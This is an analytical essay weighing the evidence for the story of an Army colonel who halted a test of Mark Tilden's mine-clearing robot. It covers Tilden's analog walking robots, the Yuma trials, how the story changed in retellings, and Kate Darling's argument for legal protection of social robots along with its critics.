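# The halted test of Mark Tilden's minesweeping robot as evidence of empathy for machines

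## Tilden's mine-clearing robots and their recorded tests, 1994 to 2000

In 2007 the Washington Post reported that a US Army colonel had halted a test of a mine-clearing robot designed by Mark Tilden, who is known for his years at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to the summary in New Atlas' *The inhumane treatment of robots* (2007), the robot had lost all but one of its legs to explosions, and the colonel, distressed to see it hobble toward the next mine, called the demonstration inhumane.

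Writers on robot ethics have since used the story as evidence that people feel for machines. Anthropomorphism means attributing human or animal traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that may lack them. Empathy for a machine is distress or concern at what happens to it, whether or not it feels anything. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. A person can wince at a crushed toy without believing that the toy has interests. If the story is accurate, the colonel's distress would be a case of empathy for a machine, but it would not establish whether the machine has moral status.

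The story's credibility depends partly on what Tilden's robots could do and where he tested them. Documents from the 1990s cover both.

### How a nervous net makes a robot walk

Tilden called his machines biomorphic robots, meaning machines modelled on the form and reflexes of simple animals. A nervous net, which is an analog circuit of coupled oscillators, drove their legs without the digital computer that conventional robots of the time used. An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle at its own pace, and two oscillators are coupled when the state of one affects the timing of the other.

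The clearest account of the circuit comes from Still and Tilden, in *Controller for a four legged walking machine*, who built a stripped-down version with a body nine centimetres long and two motors. The front motor swings the front legs back and forth. The hind motor rocks the body from side to side, which takes the weight off one front leg and then the other. Four electronic elements, joined in a ring, control both motors. Each element consists of a capacitor and a resistor feeding an inverter, a component whose output is low when its input is high. When the voltage arriving at an element jumps from 0 to 5 volts, the voltage at the inverter jumps too and then leaks away exponentially, at a rate that depends on the resistance R and the capacitance C. The inverter's output stays at zero until the leaking voltage falls from its peak, Vmax, to the inverter's threshold, Vth. That takes a time

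T = RC ln(Vmax/Vth)

after which the output steps back up to 5 volts, and this step sets off the next element in the ring. A pulse therefore travels round and round, and as it passes it turns each motor one way and then the other. With one pulse in the ring, the robot walked slowly backward. With two, it trotted forward. A light sensor or a feeler can change a resistance, which changes T for one element and makes the robot turn, and a touch can also switch the ring from one gait to the other, so that the robot backs away from what it has hit. There is no program anywhere in this.

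Tilden (1997), in *The Design of "Living" Biomech Machines*, put the smallest control core for a capable four-legged walker at 12 transistors, all on one chip. His parts list for the 0.7-kilogram walker Walkman 1.5 includes 32 transistors, most of them for driving the motors.

In Tilden's fuller designs, the legs also affect the ring. Bains (1999) explained in *Light Constructions* that the more force a limb meets, the more it pushes back, and a disturbance in one part of the circuit soon reaches all the others. If something blocks a leg, the load disrupts the rhythm until the oscillators settle into a new one. In the Smithsonian magazine article *Redefining Robots*, Trachtman (2000) described how Tilden set Walkman down with a hind leg in the hole of a thick roll of tape. The trapped leg lifted higher and more slowly, while the free hind leg took many quick steps, until the trapped leg cleared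 the rim. Tilden put the leg back in the hole, and the robot got free on its third try. If a leg is missing, no push comes back from that part of the circuit, and the net settles into a rhythm that works with the remaining legs.

Tilden and his Los Alamos colleague Brosl Hasslacher, a physicist, explained this resettling with the mathematics of mode locking. When two oscillators have natural frequencies whose ratio is close to a simple fraction, such as 1/2 or 3/4, coupling pulls the ratio to exactly that fraction and holds it there. Stronger coupling captures a wider range of starting ratios. When a load on a leg changes the coupling, the pair slips out of one ratio and locks into another, which an onlooker sees as a new gait. Above a critical coupling strength, the captured ranges overlap and chaos soon follows, so the designer has to keep the coupling weaker than that. This explanation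 was more a plausible sketch than a derivation. The two men conceded that equations of motion for a real robot on real ground were difficult, perhaps impossible, to write out, and Tilden called the technology "currently a 'Black Art'".

This explains why a damaged machine looks determined. In Still and Tilden's version, the ring can run without any signal from the legs, so tearing one off should leave the rhythm unchanged and the motors would keep driving whatever remained. In the fuller designs, the rhythm also shifts and the stumps start to move differently, which looks very much like a change of plan. Neither circuit has a part that detects damage and stops the motors. But a hurt animal trying to get away moves in much the same way, and people who watched the robots immediately made the comparison. Tilden bent two of a walking robot's four legs out of shape in front of Trachtman and put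 the robot down again. It dragged itself forward on the stumps, looking, Trachtman wrote, "painfully like a big grasshopper that some kid has tortured". Elsewhere in the article, Trachtman credited the robots with "true grit".

Trachtman also thought that a digital robot would have immense trouble carrying on like this. That was already doubtful in 2000. Discover's *Biobots*, published that September, described iRobot's Ariel, a six-legged robot for finding mines on the sea floor near beaches, whose software switched to a five-legged gait when one leg failed. In 2014 researchers broke a leg of another six-legged robot, and within two minutes its trial-and-error algorithm found a way to keep it moving, according to Physics Today's *Damaged robot can adapt and keep going* (2014). Digital robots drew a similar reaction from onlookers, too. Hamacher (2015), in *Robots are learning how to limp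 like animals*, relayed a remark from the news site The Verge that watching a spidery machine struggle on after losing a limb feels like watching a wounded animal. The impression seems to come from the movement, whatever kind of circuit produces it.

### The 1995 proposal

Mine clearing was an early proposed use of this technology. In *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines*, a paper for a symposium at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Tilden (1995) argued that the only way to be sure of having found and removed a mine is to step on it. To keep animals and children from being the ones to do so, he proposed large numbers of cheap, disposable, solar-powered walking robots that would "stomp over" a minefield and set off every mine in it.

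Tilden reasoned that a walking robot puts more than twice its weight on each leg in turn, so a 40-pound robot would press down with more than 80 pounds. That was more than enough to trigger a standard mine, but the robot would still be light enough to roll with the blast. Its slim steel legs would give the explosion little surface to push against. He foresaw four possible results: the leg would flex and the robot would carry on; the robot would flip over and walk on its knees; it would lose part of a leg and carry on; or the blast would shatter it. To allow for the last case, the robot had to cost less to make than the average mine, which he put at $27. Tilden thought mass production might achieve this, though $27 is an ambitious price for 40 pounds of motors, steel and solar cells.

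Tilden therefore planned for the robots to be damaged. He imagined handing them to farmers in poor countries, who would judge progress by the detonations they heard, the footprints on the field and how battered the robots were. An unprepared visitor might see the damage as maiming, but Tilden counted it as a sign that the work was going well.

Tilden said a walking robot needed at least three legs and thought four were enough for most jobs. By that standard, the one-legged robot in the colonel story was no longer a walker, although it might still have dragged itself along, as the bent robot did for Trachtman.

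Tilden presented his clearance rates as guesses, writing that he had no data and had scaled the figures up from the abilities of his existing prototypes. He estimated that one 40-pound robot might sweep an acre to 99 percent in as little as a month of sunny weather, and that a hundred might reach 99.9 percent in a day. He judged the technology "too slow for military purposes" because his robots could not yet walk as fast as a man. That does not make an Army audience implausible, since clearing old shells from a firing range, like clearing mines from a farmer's field, does not require speed.

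Twelve years before the Post story about the colonel, Tilden wrote in the paper that his robots were "alive" in the way that ants are. He said they could not reproduce, but they fought to keep themselves going locally. They would react to an explosion, but in his view they were not intelligent enough to "understand" that they were in a minefield or to wish they were somewhere else. By this account, they could not dread the next mine, though Tilden did not discuss pain. He also described their behavior with words such as "living", "fight" and "survival", which probably did not discourage other people from anthropomorphizing them.

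### The tests at Yuma

By the spring of 1996, Tilden was negotiating a contract that could have some of his robots sweeping a US Army testing range for unexploded munitions by the end of the year. Arthur (1996) reported this from a robot show in Glasgow, in *Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army*. The robot on display was a "snakebot" about two feet long. Tilden planned a seven-foot version, heavy enough to set off mines, and a five-foot-high walking machine for the same job.

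The most detailed record of a field test is *Autonomous Biomorphic Robots as Platforms for Sensors* (LA-UR-96-3222), the final report of a one-year Los Alamos project by Tilden, Hasslacher and colleagues. The team took six robots to the Yuma Test Range, in the Arizona desert, only to see whether they could move and survive. The long-term goal was a machine that could carry sensors for dealing with unexploded ordnance. This was a different job from the stomping of 1995, when Tilden had described sensors as an expensive and difficult addition.

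The team ran the robots in full sunlight on concrete, sand, gravel and what is locally called malpais, here rocks of one to three centimetres set in hard-baked soil. Early-afternoon temperatures near the ground were between 125 and 150 degrees Fahrenheit (52 to 66 degrees Celsius). The heat degraded the solar cells until every solar-powered robot failed. The control circuits kept working, except for the part that started two of the simpler robots moving. None of the simpler machines moved well on natural ground, because they dug themselves into the sand or caught their feet between the rocks. A battery-powered walker performed best on rough terrain. It had touch sensors and padded feet and moved towards light, and its persistent leg motion usually got it over or around obstacles.

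Tilden and colleagues did not mention any mine exploding, or any mine being on the test ground. They brought up explosions only when suggesting that someone might design a mine detonator that could survive several blasts and still function, as the robot in the colonel story had done. If the successful walker was anything like Walkman 1.5, Tilden's own rule would also give it a footfall of only about three pounds, far below the 80 he had in mind for setting off mines. A test with real mines would have needed a much bigger robot. He may have had one, since by 1997 he was describing machines up to several metres long, but none of that size appears in the account of Yuma.

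Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Physics Division Progress Report 1995–1996* describes trials with a mock mine. In September 1996 Tilden's most successful walker, carrying a prototype magnetic sensor, found "its footing, True North, and a mock magnetic mine" in repeated trials on a Yuma range, where the ground was at about 140 degrees. It was the first device at the range to do so entirely on its own in full desert conditions. These trials may have taken place on the same visit as the six-robot test or on a later one, because the other report doesn't date that test. The robot only had to find the dummy mine. The project was meant to lead "eventually" to destroying ordnance, but in its first year Tilden had settled for robots that could survive the desert with a minimal sensor.

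Two journalists' accounts go further. The Christian Science Monitor's *This Is Not Your Father's Robot*, from April 1998, credits Tilden in one sentence with a robot that found an unexploded mine and intentionally stepped on it. It gives no place or date and doesn't mention whether anything blew up. The sentence could describe a live test recorded nowhere else, or the September 1996 trial with the word "mock" left out. Bains gave more detail, writing that the team designed many types of machine to detect and gather ordnance at Yuma, and that these tended not to "live" very long but did find and collect some of it. One machine, the "ground pounder", had the sole job of triggering buried mines. This is the closest match to the colonel's robot in print before 2007, and it makes the story much less far-fetched. Bains did not say whether the ground pounder ever set off a mine or how many legs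 it had.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Physics Division Progress Report 1997–1998* lists no robot of Tilden's among the projects of the Biophysics group, to which he belonged. The group's one landmine project, done for the Army, tested a way of detecting mines by radio waves and used simulated mines. The absence of a robot from the report is weak evidence against a live test, because the Army might have kept the records of a demonstration on an Army range, and short project summaries leave out a great deal.

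It is only partly clear who paid for the mine work. In a July 1998 note, Tilden listed the "Yuma Flats proving grounds" among his "interest and funding sources", along with NASA, the Department of Defense and its research agency DARPA. He also listed detecting and destroying mines and munitions as a current application. The note does not separate funders from interested parties, so it does not establish whether the 1996 contract was signed. DARPA did fund some of his research. Trachtman quoted its funding officer, Bill Warren, who was delighted that something so simple could find land mines.

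"We built de-mining robots, grass cutters. We built everything," Tilden told Discover in 2000. "But they didn't sell!" He blamed the customers, saying they had learned from films to expect a metal butler with a human personality and had no use for a machine that just roamed about and did its job.

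## The 2007 newspaper story, its source and its retellings

None of these records from the 1990s mentions a colonel. The earliest mention of him is from May 2007, when Joel Garreau of the Washington Post opened an article about soldiers and their robots with the story of the halted test. The account below relies on other people's summaries and quotations of Garreau's article rather than the article itself.

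### The story and its one named witness

New Atlas published the fullest early summary on 9 May 2007. It describes a five-foot robot shaped like a stick insect. Tilden meant it to step on landmines, adapt after each blast and keep going on its remaining legs. When it was down to one leg, the colonel ordered Tilden to stop the test.

Kate Darling, then an intellectual property researcher at the MIT Media Lab, retold the story in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) and quoted two of Garreau's sentences. In the first, the colonel cannot bear "the pathos" of seeing the "burned, scarred and crippled machine" crawl on with one leg left. In the second, he calls the test inhumane.

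Neither sentence quotes the colonel directly. The pathos is the narrator's description of the colonel's feelings, and even "inhumane" is reported speech. Garreau may have interviewed the colonel, but no reteller mentions it, and none gives the colonel's name or unit. Tilden is the only person they name as having been there, so he is probably the source. He had reason to like the story. By 2000 he was complaining that his de-mining robots had not sold, and the story described one that worked so well that the colonel could not bear to watch. This motive doesn't show that he made the story up, but it is a good reason to want a second witness.

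Garreau gave more detail when he had it. *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*, a bioethics blog post by Kelly Hills, quotes another episode from the same article, about a bomb-disposal robot called Scooby-Doo. Garreau named a witness for that episode, Bogosh, who described the battle list painted on the side of the robot's head and the technician who wanted his wrecked robot back. If Garreau had also named the colonel, someone would probably have repeated the name.

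The date of the test is just as vague. New Atlas wrote that it happened "recently" and that Tilden still worked at Los Alamos, which is hard to reconcile with his career. In an interview from 2013 or later, Tilden told Joanne Pransky, an editor at the journal *Industrial Robot*, that he had been "the entire robotics department" at Los Alamos for a decade, and that the toy company WowWee approached him after seeing him in television documentaries. By 2005 he was designing humanoid toys for WowWee. If the minesweeper was a Los Alamos machine, the test probably took place some years before Garreau's 2007 story, perhaps as far back as the Yuma trials, so the story may have relied on a memory about ten years old.

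There is more evidence for where the test took place. Nathan Heller's New Yorker article *If Animals Have Rights, Should Robots?* (2016) places it in Arizona and cites the Post for the colonel's reason. Heller most likely found the location in Garreau's article and the other retellers left it out. If so, the story's setting fits what Tilden is known to have done, since the Yuma range is in Arizona.

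The story so far has one probable source, and no second witness, film or Army record has come to light. *Army Colonel Shows Compassion...for Robot* (2008) links to a video of a more primitive machine because the blogger looked for one of the robot and found none. Four general web searches for the event, and one search each of a large scientific preprint server, the medical index PubMed and Wikipedia, found only retellings. Those places were unlikely to hold a range log, and none of the searches covered Army or film archives. Footage may exist, since Tilden says television crews often filmed him in his Los Alamos years.

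### How well the story fits the record

Some of what Tilden did in the 1990s makes the story easier to believe. The robots known to have walked at Yuma were probably too light to trigger a mine, but he could build bigger ones. The five-foot-high mine-detonating walker that Arthur reported in March 1996 was only a plan, but Tilden did build a robot of that height at some point. A photograph in Pransky's interview shows him with it, a spider robot called "Roswell".

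Roswell may not be the robot in the story. The machine New Atlas described was five feet long, not five feet high, and resembled a stick insect. The photograph is undated, and its caption does not mention mines. The mine-triggering "ground pounder" that Bains described is closer in purpose to the robot in the story, but nobody recorded its size or described its legs.

However, Tilden's team is known to have published an account of only one field test. The test went badly, and the team reported no explosions. Someone who knew only that account would not expect the team to produce a robot that could walk through a minefield and survive several blasts.

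But the account covers six robots in a one-year project whose aim was to carry sensors, so it would not mention a later demonstration with a larger machine even if one took place. We can't infer much from the failure about what Tilden could do two or three years later, because the same test showed him which design coped best with rough ground. The evidence in favour is also inconclusive, because inventors plan many machines that they never test, and a contract under negotiation in March may have come to nothing by the summer.

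The story also makes two separate claims. The first is that one of Tilden's legged robots set off live mines in front of an Army officer, which is fairly plausible given his plans, his dealings with Yuma, and the ground pounder. The second is that the officer stopped the test because he could not bear to watch. Only the second claim concerns empathy, and no document about robots from the 1990s could settle it.

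In Darling's version, the robot loses exactly one leg to each mine, a detail that looks polished. In his 1995 proposal, Tilden predicted more varied outcomes, from a flexed leg to a shattered robot. A real test could have gone leg by leg, with luck, but anecdotes also tend to become this neat after a few retellings, and that could happen to a true story as easily as to a false one.

### What Tilden said about getting attached

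In 2007 the Post reported that an officer would not let a minesweeping robot finish its job. Tilden had been making the story's point by 1996, when Arthur reported his reply to people who called his insect-like machines ugly: "You can't have a minesweeping robot that looks cute." People would get attached to it, he said, and then they would not send it out to do its job.

There are at least three ways to explain the match. Something like the colonel's outburst may already have happened by March 1996, and Tilden was passing on what he had learned from it. But the Army contract was still under discussion then, so a live demonstration on an Army range would have been unusually early. Tilden may instead have foreseen the problem and later run into it. People who build machines to be blown up in front of others probably think about how it will look. A less flattering explanation is that he held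 the view first, and an incident at a test, perhaps a milder one, grew over the years into a story that illustrated it.

This last explanation is doubtful because the story does not illustrate Tilden's view very well. In 1996 he thought that ugliness would keep a robot's owners from growing fond of it. The robot in the story looked like a scorched stick insect, a design Heller called "unlovable", and the colonel was upset anyway. If Tilden had invented the anecdote to support his remark, a robot with big eyes would have suited his purpose better. In the story his precaution seems to fail, because people can pity an ugly thing if it moves as though it were hurt. This counts only slightly in the story's favour, since a good storyteller may also prefer the version with the twist.

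In 2013 Tilden appeared to take the opposite view. When the website Robohub asked a panel of roboticists about the future of warfare, he replied that "Machines beating on machines has no emotional connection for us" (Tilden, 2013, *Mark Tilden on "How will robots shape the future of warfare?"*). Read literally, this conflicts with the colonel's reaction, because a landmine is a machine of a sort and the colonel minded the damage it did to the robot.

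Tilden's 2013 statement drew on his years of staging robot games, where he had noticed that spectators did not care about fights between autonomous robots. He explained that no human ego gained or lost by the result. People follow a fight when they have someone to root for, but the colonel was watching a single machine lose its legs one at a time while it tried to keep walking. A person can be bored by a robot boxing match and still wince at that. The two statements are compatible as long as the 2013 one applies only to contests.

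It is still odd that Tilden left the colonel out, since he was writing about robots in war and how people feel when they watch them. If the story is true, he had seen the best-known counterexample to his own sentence from a few yards away. But the piece is only a few paragraphs long, and it soon moves on to what worried him more, the first broadcast of a humanoid soldier machine hurting people. He did not mention the mine test to Pransky either, and she did not ask about his mine-clearing work. Neither omission is much evidence against the story. If he has ever told the story under his own name, or confirmed it, that would be better evidence than any of the retellings.

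### What the retellers changed

The retellings differ on almost everything except the colonel.

| Year | Retelling | Legs at the start | Legs at the end | Officer | Place | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | New Atlas | No number | One | Army colonel | Not given | Tilden |
| 2007 | Futurismic | No number | One | US Army colonel | Not given | Not given |
| 2008 | *Army Colonel Shows Compassion...for Robot* | No number ("centipede") | One | Army colonel | Los Alamos | Tilden |
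| 2012 | Darling | Six | One | Colonel in command | Not given | The US military |
| 2013 | Zuckerman, notes on a talk by Darling | Six | Two or three | Colonel in charge | Not given | The colonel |
| 2016 | Heller | No number ("centipede-like") | Not given | Army colonel | Arizona | Not given |

The second entry, Futurismic's *Inhumanity and the inhuman* (2007), appeared a day after the New Atlas piece, and its writer got the story from another blog. The 2013 entry, Ethan Zuckerman's blog post *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, contains his notes on a talk Darling gave at Harvard's Berkman Center.

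Some of the differences are easy to explain. New Atlas and Darling compared the robot to a stick insect, while Hills, Heller and the 2008 blogger compared it to a centipede. Garreau probably used both comparisons, and each writer repeated one. Only Darling's versions give the robot six legs. She may have taken the number from the article or inferred it from the comparison to a stick insect. The claim that the test took place at Los Alamos seems to come from confusion with Tilden's employer. The 2008 blogger also seems to have called the colonel a general at first. The post's title and text have "colonel", but its web address still has "general".

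Zuckerman reported "two or three legs," but Darling had written "last leg" the year before, so either she misspoke or he misheard. The slip makes the story mechanically more believable, since Tilden thought a walker needed at least three legs. It also makes the scene less pitiful, which may be why nobody else repeated it.

Other changes affect what the robot was for. The 2008 blogger wrote that it put itself back together after each explosion, which none of Tilden's circuits could do. Heller said it was designed to crawl forward until all its legs were gone, as though destruction were the goal, but Tilden hoped his machines would survive as many blasts as possible. Darling wrote that it "defused" mines, but a robot that treads on a mine sets it off. The difference matters because without the explosions the colonel would have had nothing to object to.

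The most consequential change is in who ran the test. In New Atlas's version, an inventor is showing off his robot and a visiting officer makes him stop. In Darling's, the United States military is testing a robot and the colonel in command calls off his own exercise. Neither her account nor Zuckerman's notes name Tilden, and Heller mentions only "a roboticist". Darling did credit the Post, and she may have thought her readers did not need the name. But readers of her version cannot tell that the story probably came from the man who built the robot, and they are likely to assume the Army reported it.

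None of these writers seems to have done any new reporting. None offers a new quotation from the colonel or claims to have asked Tilden about the test, and the closest anyone came to checking the story was the 2008 blogger's search for a video. Despite the retellings, the only support for the story is still one newspaper article. Scholars also cite that article for other claims. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) lists it, with the author's name misspelled as "Gerreau", among its sources for the claim that soldiers bury and "promote" their robots. That claim does not depend on the colonel's story being true.

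Retellings also made assumptions about the colonel's past. New Atlas supposed that seeing real casualties had clouded his judgement. Futurismic's writer took him as proof that the military's "heartless hard men" are a myth. Darling called him "a hardened military officer" in her 2018 TED talk, *Why we have an emotional connection to robots*. None of them cites a source, and he may have seen a great deal of combat or very little. Yet much of the story's force comes from the idea that even a hardened officer could not bear to watch the test.

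If the colonel had seen combat, his distress would also be harder to interpret. New Atlas hinted at this. The 2008 blogger went further, assuming that he had and arguing that the demonstration was inhumane to him because it made him relive what war does to people. On that reading, the sight of a crippled machine still upset the colonel, but his concern may have been for the soldiers it brought to mind.

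## Kate Darling's argument from the story, 2012 to 2026

Darling told the colonel's story as one example in a legal argument, not to prove that robots can suffer. She presented the argument at the We Robot conference in Miami in 2012 and published it as a book chapter in 2016. She asked whether people's habit of projecting feelings onto robots might lead lawmakers to protect some robots, much as they protect animals from cruelty.

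### The steps of the 2012 argument

Darling's argument starts from people's tendency to see autonomy and intelligence in anything that moves by itself, even when it follows a very simple rule, and then to see intentions, joy or pain in it. In a shorter version for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, she used the colonel's reaction to show that this happens even with a robot that nobody designed to arouse feelings. Robots with expressive faces and voices have a stronger effect, and knowing how they work seems to do little to prevent it. Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO reported taking it out of the room while they changed their clothes. Cynthia Breazeal, who developed the expressive robot Kismet at MIT, felt "a sharp sense of loss" when she finished her doctorate and had to leave it behind.

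Darling then considered why people protect animals. Many people hate to see someone hold a kitten by the tail. They may be thinking of the kitten's pain, but they may also just find it hard to watch a reaction they associate with suffering. She thought the law gave some support to the second explanation. Americans have banned the slaughter of horses for meat, although no biological difference between horses and cows justifies treating them differently. Few people cared about saving whales until they heard recordings of whale song. If people protect animals because they relate to them, regardless of the animals' capacities, they may one day also want to protect social robots, which have a body and some autonomy and are designed to interact with people socially.

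In a passage of the conference paper quoted by the legal blog post *Silicon Rights* (2012), Darling argued that whether lawmakers should grant that wish depends on what law is for. If law is a social contract that records the rules most people agree on, a widespread wish to protect robots should become law. If law exists to steer people towards the common good, lawmakers must first weigh the advantages and disadvantages. Even then, she saw a practical reason to go along with strong public feeling, since people may stop complying with laws that ignore it.

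Her other reason for protection comes from Immanuel Kant's argument about animals, which she summarized as "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons". This reason does not depend on public demand. It rests on an indirect duty, one that concerns a thing but is owed to people. A parent who stops a toddler from kicking a robot pet is partly saving an expensive toy, but also teaching the child not to kick cats or other children.

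Darling admitted that protection would limit what owners could do with their property and might discourage research. By making social robots more valuable, it might also encourage companies to exploit people's attachment to them. Someone would also have to decide what counts as mistreating a robot, or as its death.

The colonel's story, if true, supports only the psychological step. He stopped one test and, as far as anyone has reported, did not ask for a law. For his reaction to become the public demand in Darling's argument, many people would have to share it and feel it strongly enough to restrict what others do with their own machines. The story does not support the Kantian step either, because nobody checked whether the people at the range treated each other worse afterwards.

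Darling's argument from animals has a different weakness. Horses, cows and whales can all suffer, so her examples show people using sentiment to choose which feeling creatures to protect. Sentiment might not be enough to protect something that feels nothing. Laws against desecrating corpses might have been a better precedent, since a corpse feels nothing and the law protects it largely for the sake of the living.

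The law Darling was considering would probably not have protected the minesweeper, even though it was her example of how easily people feel for machines. She suggested a legal definition that covers only robots specifically designed to interact socially with people, and she acknowledged that it might leave out robots that engage people by accident, including the military ones. A definition broad enough to include the minesweeper would have to cover any machine that people happen to pity. An owner could hardly know in advance which machines those were, since people might not have pitied Tilden's robot, for example, until it began to limp.

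### Three readings of "inhumane"

The colonel's one reported word can mean at least three things, and they have different implications for the robot.

The colonel may have meant that the test wronged the robot. If so, the robot must have moral status, since nobody can wrong a thing that lacks it. *Can we wrong a robot?* lists three standard grounds for moral status: a thing's intrinsic properties, people's responses to it, and the value of relationships with it. The minesweeper's properties make a weak case, since its circuits were simple and Tilden had a low estimate of its mind. The case would have to rest on the colonel's response, or on some relationship that had formed by the time the robot had one leg left.

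Or the colonel may have meant that the test was bad for the people watching, because it distressed them or might harden them. That reading doesn't require the robot to have any moral status. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, explained the difference with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was only acting. Nobody hurt the actor, but some participants were badly shaken, and one searched the newspaper's death notices for his supposed victim. Birhane and van Dijk argued that an abused robot is in the actor's position, so the only possible victims are the abuser and perhaps society at large. The comparison is not exact, because Milgram's participants thought the pain was real, whereas the colonel presumably knew he was looking at a machine.

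The sight may instead have reminded him of wounded soldiers, a possibility the 2008 blogger raised. In that case the robot matters only because it resembled them. A film or a burned dummy might have upset him just as much, and any resulting duty would be to show some tact towards people who have seen such injuries. It would not extend to robots in general, or even to most audiences.

We can't tell from the story which of these the colonel meant, because stopping the test makes sense on all three. If he would have objected even with nobody watching, he probably thought the test wronged the robot. If he would have calmly watched a wheeled robot lose its wheels one by one, he was probably upset because Tilden's robot resembled an injured body. No one is known to have asked him. People usually call a test inhumane when they think it has a victim, which slightly favors the reading that the robot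 was wronged, but the word may be Garreau's or Tilden's rather than the colonel's. Even if he believed the test wronged the robot, he could have been mistaken.

### Objections and replies

Darling anticipated the common objection that the law should protect only things that can suffer, and introduced it with a line from Kurt Cobain about fish having no feelings. Part of her reply was that the law does not follow this rule even for animals. That is reasonable as a prediction about what legislatures will do, but weak as a defense of protecting robots, since the unequal treatment of horses and cows could just as well be a reason to treat cows better. She conceded that someone might accept her account of animal law and still want laws to rest on morally consistent criteria. The Kantian argument is a better reply because it doesn't require the robot to feel anything.

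The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made a different complaint about concern for robots in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people have limited time and attention for social relationships and should give it to one another rather than to machines. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she denied that sensing, acting and speaking were enough to make a robot a person. In her view, people have obligations regarding robots but not to them. To ensure this, she wanted builders to mass-produce robots' bodies and back up their memories, so that no one would hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire.

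Bryson's objection is especially strong for mine clearance. Any mine that the robot does not step on stays in the ground, where a person or an animal could step on it. Halting a test does little harm, but an officer who halted a real clearance operation out of pity for the machine would put people at risk.

But Bryson's remedy might not have worked on the colonel. Tilden had planned his minesweepers to be cheap, disposable and nothing like a human being, which is close to what Bryson recommends, and the colonel reportedly still pitied one. Even if a builder makes a robot that nobody owes anything, people may still feel that they owe it something. Bryson later accepted something like this in Princeton CITP's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, where she wrote that emotional engagement with humanoid machines "may be inevitable". She hoped that educating the public and a British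 design principle against exploiting vulnerable users would help. But *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), an article on social robots and informed consent, raises the possibility that people who know what a robot is will still fail to treat it accordingly.

Birhane and van Dijk went further than Bryson and argued that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. In their view, robots are part of how people act in the world, as a cane is for a blind person. By that account, the minesweeper is a tool people use to probe the ground. They also thought that debates about robot rights draw attention away from people whom machines already harm, through biased software, surveillance and badly paid data work. They gave the example of Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who was trapped in the road when a delivery robot blocked the ramp to the sidewalk. They wrote that asking about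 the robot's right to be there is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

This criticism is weaker against Darling than against people who want rights for robots for the robots' own sake, because both of her reasons for protecting robots concern what people want and how they might come to treat each other. Birhane and van Dijk allowed that society may have reasons to reject cruelty to robots if it makes people worse. Whether the debate takes attention away from human welfare is a factual question, and they gave examples of neglected harms but did not measure lost attention. Darling doubts that affection is so limited. She has pointed out that some psychologists once wrongly feared that pets would weaken people's bonds with each other.

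The Kantian argument also depends on the factual claim that cruelty to robots spreads to people. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, the philosopher Evan Selinger (2021) raised this claim with Darling and compared it to the long dispute over violent video games, where most players seem able to keep the game separate from the rest of life. She agreed that the question was empirical and that "we just don't have the empirical answers yet". She added that campaigners for animals in the 1800s had also warned that cruelty would spread to people, without "a shred of evidence", and that the warning caught on partly because it flattered prejudices about how the lower classes behaved. The campaigners' argument was very successful in changing the law, even though nobody had shown that it was true.

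### The relational view

All these objections assume that a robot's moral standing is separate from people's feelings about it. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject that separation. In *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010), Coeckelbergh argued that the usual arguments about moral consideration all depend on what an entity, or the person dealing with it, really is. That invites skepticism, because nobody can be certain which inner features another entity has. He proposed starting instead from the features people experience in a robot, within a particular relation to it and that relation's social setting.

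Gunkel also had a political worry, because people have often used lists of required properties to exclude others, including women and slaves. He sees the same habit in the quick dismissal of robots. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) again argued against deciding who counts morally by rationality, sentience or species.

For a relationalist, the colonel's distress is part of what anyone would have to consider when deciding how to treat the robot, though it doesn't settle the matter. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, asked for "less certainty and more caution and patience" in judging moral standing, and for attention to the language, spoken and unspoken, in which people recognize suffering.

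The colonel and Tilden related to this robot differently, which is a problem for the view that standing depends on relations. The colonel saw a cripple. Tilden had written that a battered robot was a sign of progress, and he would presumably have let it continue. Someone has to decide whose relation counts, and it is hard to see how to do that without going back to what the robot can feel. The wider setting might settle the question, but an Army test of a disposable machine would favor Tilden's view.

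Birhane and van Dijk objected that Coeckelbergh makes it equally valid to perceive a robot as a mere machine or as an intelligent other. They also disliked the comparison with emancipation, because listing slaves and women alongside robots demeans those people. *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021) questions whether relationalists escape human chauvinism if a robot's standing depends on how humans relate to it. An unloved robot that could suffer would do badly under such a rule, as unloved animals do now.

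### Darling's later position

Darling has become more cautious about basing law on people's feelings for robots. *The New Breed* (2021) compares robots with animals throughout, as partners whose abilities differ from ours, and its last part covers violence, empathy and rights. When Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia in 2017, Darling considered it basically a publicity stunt and was more curious about why it had attracted so much attention.

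In the interview with Selinger that spring, she said her views might have changed since her early work. She still predicted that people would want to stop violence against some lifelike robots, and agreed that the choice of robots would be arbitrary, as it has been with animals. But she added, "I'm not saying it's the best path." She hoped that talking about robots would make people notice their own inconsistency. In Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, an interview about the book, she warned that people might come to care more about a robot that feels nothing than about a slug in the backyard. The colonel is an uncomfortable example of this, because he probably would not have stopped the test for a real stick insect in the same minefield.

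Darling was leading a research team on robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute when she gave a spring lecture at Duke University. According to Duke Sanford, the university's public policy school, she emphasized movement. Engineers built the four-legged robot Spot for stability and mobility, but people who watch it can hardly help feeling that it has a will of its own. She had used the story of the colonel to make the same point in 2012.

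Darling's policy concern has shifted towards protecting people from companies. She described companion apps that use emotional cues to sell upgrades, and said that only regulation could deal with them. She also said that people who rush to help a stranded delivery robot tend to overlook how inaccessible the streets are, a point similar to Birhane and van Dijk's complaint about the blocked ramp.

### Designing machines that evoke fitting reactions

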